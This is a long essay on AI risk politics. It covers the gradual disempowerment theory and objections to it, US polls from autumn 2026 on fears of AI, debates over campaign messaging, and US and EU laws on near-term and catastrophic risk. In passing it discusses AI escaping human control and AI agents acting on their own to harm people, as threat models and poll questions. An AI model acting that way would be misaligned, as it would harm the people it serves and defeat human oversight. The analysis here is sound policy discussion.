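*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden shock. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also serve people because they need people's work and money. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs workers, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, states and firms would lose a strong reason to serve people.

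The process starts with job displacement. A company that insists on human workers and managers loses business to rivals that don't, so even reluctant employers switch to AI. Wages stop being households' main source of income. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, so it gains less from educating its citizens or keeping them content. If machines also replace police officers and soldiers, nobody is left who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

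All of this could happen even if AI systems obeyed their owners, so solving misalignment wouldn't prevent it. The usual safeguards may not help much either. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Culture could drift in the same way. Beliefs that badly harm their holders have tended to die out because the communities that held them failed. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response, accepts that this limit would weaken once society no longer needed productive people. AI systems could then keep a harmful ideology going by themselves.

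Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than they are today but no longer steer their economy or government. In the absolute version, they can't meet their basic needs, because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Only the absolute version leads to extinction, and the step from relative to absolute is among the weaker parts of the argument. An economy that produces far more than today's could feed everyone with a small share of its output. The argument is that it wouldn't, because nobody with power would still have a reason to insist on it.

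Today's weaker hiring of young people in some exposed occupations is very far from this scenario and provides little evidence for or against the theory. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages therefore wouldn't refute the theory, which makes it hard to test before it is too late.

### The disputed premises

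Economists disagree about whether AI will replace nearly all labour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect workers to become more productive with AI and retrain where necessary, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may take over the complex ones too. History can't settle this, because no earlier machine could do most kinds of thinking.

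Governments may also have a fiscal reason to resist automation, at least for a while. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the economies of the European Union. Its main version assumes that investors supply as much capital as firms want at a constant rate of return. In that version, automation raises wages but lowers labour's share of income, which worsens public deficits because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. If a government taxed labour at 40% and capital at 20%, it would lose €20 for every €100 that moved from wages to profits, unless growth made up for it. It would still need workers for their taxes, unless it introduced a new tax on capital.

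Political scientists dispute the claim that a state stops serving people once it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, whose income comes largely from oil or other resources. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison, but wrongly describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power, which fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

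It isn't clear that oil makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that relying on natural resources did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If institutions matter this much, the best time to strengthen them is before AI companies pay most of the taxes. The token-tax paper similarly recommends that governments tax AI use while they still have a reason to.

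Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. Most of them no longer work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that pensioners live alongside workers who expect to retire too, and that no country has ever had a population made up almost entirely of people the economy doesn't need. But that also means nobody knows how such a country would behave.

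Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make revolts nearly impossible. But *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because outsiders could hack the systems, AI agents would have no loyalty to the regime, and more citizens would be redundant and angry. These threats could endanger a dictator without helping citizens.

People might also keep some power by owning shares in AI companies. In an online reply to Kulveit, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence after the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay with the opposite lesson, since English landowners began with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Both readings can be right, because many aristocrats lost power but stayed comfortable under laws that other people kept to protect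 property. Humans without economic power would need AI-run institutions to do the same for them.

### Could societies adapt faster?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that hardly resist as harms worsen one another and push them towards disaster. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Institutions also differ between countries, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. European welfare states, for example, could absorb job losses that would cause upheaval elsewhere.

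This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. But neither theory explains why every attempt at correction should fail. Resistance can fail too, as it did when the textile workers tried to stop the machines. Jedlička also warns that conflict over AI could be highly disruptive, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

The outcome depends on how fast a society repairs damage as well as on how fast AI causes it. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year, and a society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. Damage then levels off at 50 units (10 ÷ 0.2). If the society repairs only a tenth each year, it approaches 100. If collapse becomes likely at 60 units, the second society reaches that level in its ninth year, while the first never does. But if damage also slows repair, for example because distrust makes reforms harder to pass, the first society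 could reach 60 too. Nobody has measured these rates for a real society.

Aviation and medicine became much safer as regulators and professionals learned from accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this as a substantial reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, but points out that past success doesn't show that safeguards for AI will be good enough or ready in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ways to make societies more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, but describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that governments and companies should keep monitoring AI's effects on society, because certifying a system once would miss harms that emerge later.

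Slow harms are also easy to miss. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a tester who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations, the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

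Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate. They cite some evidence of such a loop on social media, where one study found that people whose angry posts won approval were more likely to post angrily again. It is still unknown whether chatbots have a similar effect, and whether it could weaken a whole society.

### What the view means for the two framings

If every harm that might contribute to a collapse counts as existential, the word also covers bad schools and bank fraud. Kasirzadeh limits this problem by acknowledging that many social harms have no existential implications. A sensible test is whether removing a harm would noticeably lower the chance of an unrecoverable disaster. A faked nude of a pupil fails that test, even though it may hurt her badly. "Risk factor" is a better term for harms that might pass, because anyone who uses it has to name the larger danger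 and explain the link.

The view that near-term harms could add up to a catastrophe gives the near-term camp less support than it seems to. Harm to children plays no real part in Kasirzadeh's scenario or in the links Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, and election disinformation matters mainly because it erodes trust. A government that chose near-term measures by how much they reduced the risk of a collapse would be applying the catastrophe camp's standard, and it would put secure power grids and trusted health agencies well ahead of safer companion chatbots.

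This view doesn't rule out decisive risks either. Kasirzadeh wants central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, plus a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind countries that didn't.

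## What voters worry about and what politicians should tell them

A government that wants to limit AI needs voters to support it, or at least not to punish it. In autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI and wanted stricter rules, but other issues mattered more to their votes. Politicians who want to act on AI therefore disagree about which danger to talk about.

### The polls of autumn 2026

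In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Most (86%) supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it.

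The 52% is not a majority for the near-term framing, because the question separates misuse from AI acting alone, and either could be a catastrophe. People who use AI to harm humanity could be fraudsters, but the description better fits terrorists building a biological weapon.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs.

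AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. So when people could rate each goal separately, they gave a goal associated with catastrophe about as much importance as a near-term one.

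In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten American adults said they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade, while 6% expect it to increase them. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI, including its effect on jobs, had cooled most among young adults.

In March 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. These figures may not show how voters now rank the risks of AI. YouGov asked about technology in general, so some people probably had social media in mind, and it ran the poll six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

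### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI vary widely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), voters judged whether extinction was likely. In a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), respondents estimated how large the chance was.

| Poll | When in 2026 | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
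|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Landymore, on the Politico poll | September | More than 2,000 adults | There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | Adults | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

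Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could, without contradicting themselves, call it unlikely, call the chance moderate, and be very concerned. "Concerned" is especially loose because it mixes how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Even someone who puts the chance at 1% has good reason to be concerned about everyone dying. So the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans expect a catastrophe.

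Poll results also depend on which answers people are offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development outright when the alternative was to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who pick a pause when given two choices would probably prefer something in between, which would also fit the CBS result. Politicians could give quite different impressions of what the public wants by accurately quoting one poll or the other.

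Polls that don't offer "not sure" as an answer make people with no opinion take a side on something they may never have thought about. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers that option in questions about AI, and that around a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

Earlier questions can also influence later answers. In a 1948 American experiment, about 37% of people agreed that the United States should admit Communist reporters. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73%, because people who had just said yes wanted to be fair. A pollster who first asks about rogue AI agents would probably find more people who think AI development is too fast.

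Recent news probably raised the September figures. The Politico poll came out about a week after Coxon resigned and a few days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. People may have become more afraid of what AI could do to humanity without changing their minds about how it affects them day to day.

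It also matters who paid for a poll. In a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The firm defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. The definition is fair, but the mention of persuasion alone may have worried some people who had never heard the term "superintelligent AI".

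### Worried people who vote on something else

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

This is very odd if they meant it literally. Some may have ticked "likely" without much thought, and others may believe it but see nothing a politician could do. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. His example is the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the national right to abortion, which hurt Republicans far more than earlier polling had suggested.

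Alarm over Coxon's resignation didn't move AI far up voters' list of concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters from that month in which AI came last of 13 issues, although half the voters thought it was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, the New York politician who had campaigned on AI safety. Bores would surely have preferred a higher ranking, so this result is more believable than most findings from a campaigner's poll.

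On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues.

A different poll seems to contradict this. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), cites a finding that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could give that rating to as many issues as they liked, and more of them gave it to corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% may include voters who are angry about electricity bills but have no opinion about superintelligence.

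### The argument over the message

Barack Obama urged Democrats to prepare AI legislation. In response, the columnist Greg Sargent argued in *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* (2026) that most of them already had more or less the right position but made their case in terms "way too narrow" for the stakes. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben went further the next day in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026). He sees an opening for a politician to take a career-defining stand that builds on unease about both AI and an overheating planet, and to defend what is good about human intelligence.

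Critics of campaigning on catastrophic AI risk tend to overlook that it can give the winner a mandate to address that risk. A candidate who wins by promising safer chatbots for children can claim public support for that, but hardly for slowing the development of frontier models. Anyone who wants Congress to slow that development has to make the case for it at some point, and an election is a good time.

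Others would rather talk about jobs and children, because voters already know these subjects. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, put job losses first, including his own, and described self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher, wanted politicians to protect children, teenagers and privacy. But Theusch also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which robots kill everybody, so voters may not separate the two kinds of fear as neatly as campaign advisers do.

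Politicians can also mislead voters about familiar risks. A candidate who tells experienced office workers that AI is already taking their jobs is no more honest than one who presents a disputed chance of extinction as a certainty. The claim about jobs goes beyond the evidence, which so far mostly concerns young people whom firms didn't hire.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, wants to "pump the brakes" until there are rules to stop AI from doing grave harm, including mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). "Grave harm" can mean a teenager's death or human extinction, so his wording avoids choosing between them. This is good politics, but it leaves voters unsure what he would do first.

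Republicans are divided as well. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Senator Ted Cruz has worked with Democrats on a safety bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has campaigned on job losses and on chatbots that harm children. Steve Bannon, who once advised Trump, signed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

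Trump's argument about China is not especially popular. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while many more prioritized human control and protecting workers. Republicans cared about competing with China more than Democrats did. Trump's voters were almost evenly split in the Politico poll, with 44% wanting a pause and 40% wanting to keep building.

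The parties' voters may be moving apart, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In a poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

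If Democrats run against an AI apocalypse, as McKibben proposes, Republicans may start to treat the danger as a Democratic idea, as many of them did with climate change. A law on frontier models would then be harder to pass and easier to repeal. For now, the issue is open to both parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The political scientist Matt Levendusky told ScienceBlog that this offers "real potential rewards to either party".

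There is little public evidence about which message wins votes. The 2024 survey experiments with headlines about extinction measured worry, not voting. A proper test would show randomly chosen groups of voters an advertisement about jobs, children or extinction, then compare whom each group planned to vote for. Campaigns run such tests but usually keep the results private. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, obtained 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found that common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor at predicting which ones worked. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that extinction, or jobs, is the subject that wins votes.

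The AI super PACs presumably thought other subjects would move more votes, since their advertisements often left AI out.

### What happened in November

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the midterms as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. The midterms were a poor test of the two framings, because candidates talked about data centres more than any other AI issue.

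On election night, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had just won a Senate seat in Ohio, said, "I do not work for data centers." Annie Andrews promised a South Carolina where local people, rather than billionaires and data centre companies, made decisions about their communities. In *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, Hendrix (2026) collects these and other victory speeches and notes that some winners also complained about deepfakes. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

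When voters had only data centres to decide on, they sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are near-term harms, but not the harms to jobs, elections and children that critics of extinction talk usually mention.

The congressional results are much harder to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI "booster". It found that boosters made up 13 of the 15 House Republicans and two of the five Republican senators who had lost by the time it was published. Whether the House figure shows that voters punished boosters depends on how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If 85% of them were, we would expect about 13 boosters among any 15 losers, even if no voter cared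 about AI.

Democrats also did well almost everywhere. They won both chambers, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that the pro-regulation committee Tomorrow Together won all six races where it spent money. But it spent against Republicans in a year when Republicans were losing, and Hiscott and Hendrycks call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

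### Should politicians follow the public's ranking?

Even a perfect poll wouldn't settle what a representative ought to do. On the delegate view, representatives should do what their constituents want, while on the trustee view, they should use their own judgment about what is good for their constituents, even when their constituents disagree. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion. He withdrew from the 1780 election there because he expected to lose.

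The public has no stable ranking of AI risks for a delegate to follow. Near-term harms were far ahead in YouGov's March survey, but human control and workers' jobs were level in the AP-NORC poll. A delegate who goes by what decides votes would put every AI risk below the cost of living. Children and future generations can't vote, so their interests would count only as far as adults think of them.

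A delegate can learn more from the polls about specific measures than about priorities. With 86% in favour of independent safety standards, a representative who votes against them needs a good reason. The question mentioned one drawback, slower development, which makes the answer more useful than most. It didn't mention higher prices or an advantage for China, and some of that support would probably disappear once opponents brought them up.

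The trustee has a different problem. Burke's argument depends on representatives understanding a question better than voters do once they have studied it, but leading AI scientists have studied this one for years and still disagree. A member of Congress can't resolve the dispute between Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton by reading briefings for a week, and will be tempted to believe whichever expert suits their party or donors.

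The dispute still doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero. Suppose a senator hears one expert put the chance of extinction at 10% and another put it at 0.01%, and has no idea which is right. Giving each view equal weight yields about 5%, half the first expert's estimate. The senator might have good reasons to trust the sceptic more, but would have to be about 99% sure that the sceptic was right to bring the estimate down to around 0.1%. The calculation can go badly wrong, though, if the senator chooses which experts to include.

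Each view seems right about part of the problem. How likely AI is to escape human control is a factual question, and a representative with expert advisers is better placed to judge it than someone quickly answering a poll. But how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research depends on values, as does how to weigh a child's death today against a small chance of everyone's death later. Computer scientists have no special authority on these questions, and voters have as good a claim to decide them as anyone. The two parts are hard to separate in practice, because people's willingness to accept a risk depends on how large they think it is.

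Voters also do little to reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who waits until constituents demand protection may therefore act too late, whether the danger is a flood or an AI system. This supports the trustee view, but the desire to be re-elected may still discourage trustees from spending on prevention.

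Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) argues that representatives should act in their constituents' interests and explain themselves when they go against their constituents' wishes. This is a sensible limit on a trustee's freedom. A senator who wanted to put the risks of frontier models ahead of jobs could tell voters that scientists disagree about extinction and that some of the best known consider the risk substantial. The senator should also explain how the proposed law would reduce that risk, what it would cost, and what would happen in the meantime to a truck driver worried about his job.

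## What lawmakers have done about each kind of risk

Congress has passed one major law that restricts a use of AI, and it deals with fake nudes. Congress has passed no comparable law on extinction, election deepfakes or lost jobs. American states and the European Union have done more, and their record is fairly direct evidence of whether lawmakers who act on one kind of risk neglect the other. The table shows where the best-known measures stood in early December 2026.

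| Measure | Status | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | In force | Platforms remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation; prison for people who post the images |
| SB 243 (California) | In force | Companion chatbots handle suicidal users safely and protect known minors | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses |
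| GUARD Act (US) | Approved in committee, no floor vote | AI companions check ages and turn minors away | $250,000 per violation |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
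| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | In force | Developers test models, reduce severe risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Near-term harms

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, after the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate passed it without opposition. Knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent immediately became a federal crime, whether the image was real or synthetic, as IAPP explains. Platforms had another year to set up a way for people to request removal, though victims must first find the image. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part, platforms must also take down known identical copies. The fine for one image is small, but at the rate given in Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that ignored 19 valid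 requests could owe more than $1 million.

California's SB 243 followed in October 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first law on companion chatbots with protections tailored to minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must disclose that it is AI and suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexual images. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Legislature's bill text. An earlier version would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular audits by independent firms, according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature, but lawmakers removed both provisions before the bill became law.

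The GUARD Act, in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *GUARD Act*, 2025), would be much stricter. A company offering an AI companion would have to freeze every existing account until the user proved they were an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could also face criminal fines if it knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that coaxed minors into suicide or sexual conduct. The committee narrowed the original bill, which would have required age checks for all chatbots, but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000. The new definition of an AI companion is still broad. It includes chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship and respond to a user's emotional disclosures, which ChatGPT arguably does with some users.

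By the end of 2025, more than half the states had passed laws on election deepfakes, but some of these laws have failed in court. Most either require a label on such content or ban it close to an election. California passed both kinds in 2024, and a man who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris sued. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down the state's ban on deceptive election content as a violation of free speech. He also blocked a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post. An appeals court let Minnesota's criminal ban stand for procedural reasons, without deciding whether it is constitutional. Courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, so legislatures can't simply extend their laws on fake nudes to political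 deepfakes.

Lawmakers have done least about jobs. In November 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter, but no federal bill of this kind has become law. Even the wage insurance scheme for workers displaced by trade stopped taking new applicants in 2022, when Congress let its parent programme lapse. That happened months before ChatGPT appeared, so talk of extinction can't explain it.

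The EU regulates near-term harms through the AI Act of 2024. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits people's age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on dangerous models. The labelling rules have applied since August 2026. Chatbots must tell people they are machines, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. Generators must also mark their output in a form software can detect, though the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on sale more time to comply.

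### Catastrophic risk

California passed SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists losing control of a model as one way this could happen. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish certain employees who warn of a catastrophe. But SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model, and a company can comply by publishing an unambitious plan and following it.

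New York's legislature initially passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the bill before signing it in December 2025. The final version closely follows California's law, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office will oversee them.

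The EU goes furthest. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks for them to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which also worries people who care mainly about elections.

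The Trump administration has relied on informal pressure. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it said that licensing was not required. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. This is probably the strongest restraint any American authority has placed on a frontier model, and Congress didn't vote on it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

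Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made two further proposals, neither of which is law. The Next Web reported that under the company's leaked bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. A month later, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would make testing compulsory, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government stop risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

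### Which group has done better?

American lawmakers have done more about near-term harms by almost any count. Congress has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and most states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes or both. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, though a bill may never become law. Laws on catastrophic risk are much rarer.

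The laws on near-term harms also tend to attract broader support. Seven Republicans and thirteen Democrats sponsored the GUARD Act, according to the U.S. Congress's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Hawley's office announced a unanimous committee vote on April 30 in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), and Medill gives the count as 22 to 0. California's SB 243 looks more partisan because all seven of its sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). But it met little organised opposition among legislators, and FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2025) records votes of 9 to 1 and 13 to 1 in Assembly committees.

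How long each law took to enact depends on where one starts counting. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took four months from its reintroduction in January 2025, or eleven from its first introduction. SB 243 took about eight and a half months and SB 53 just under nine. But SB 53 was a second attempt after SB 1047, which was introduced almost twenty months before SB 53 was signed.

A bill's fate depended more on how much it demanded than on the type of risk it addressed. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He also vetoed limits on employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and in New York, Hochul weakened the RAISE Act. Both states generally enacted duties to disclose and report but not outright prohibitions.

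### The fight over state law

Most American rules on AI come from states, so an act of Congress that overrode them, which lawyers call preemption, could remove years of work on both kinds of risk. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with an exception for children's online safety, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal after deciding the exception was too weak. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

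An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them, again with an exception for child safety. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since, and argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). EPIC seems right that an executive order isn't enough. A federal law can override a state law, and so can an agency rule authorized by Congress, but a president's instructions to federal officials can't. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law, and SB 243, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all remained law.

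State child safety laws are less likely than other state AI laws to be overridden by Congress, though. Pressure from state officials and parents has changed several federal bills. The House's KIDS Act, which among other things would require parental controls for AI chatbots, originally displaced state laws more broadly. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a compromise let states keep and pass stricter laws, and that the House approved the bill on June 29 by 267 to 117. That is 69.5% of the votes cast, just above the two-thirds required under the fast procedure House leaders used. The GUARD Act likewise leaves in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well. There is no such exception for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

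This difference led to the clearest conflict between the two agendas. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's online safety, AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, and age verification (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Depending on the wording, legislators who accepted the deal could have gained protections for children but lost California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risks. Free speech groups objected to the deal for other reasons.

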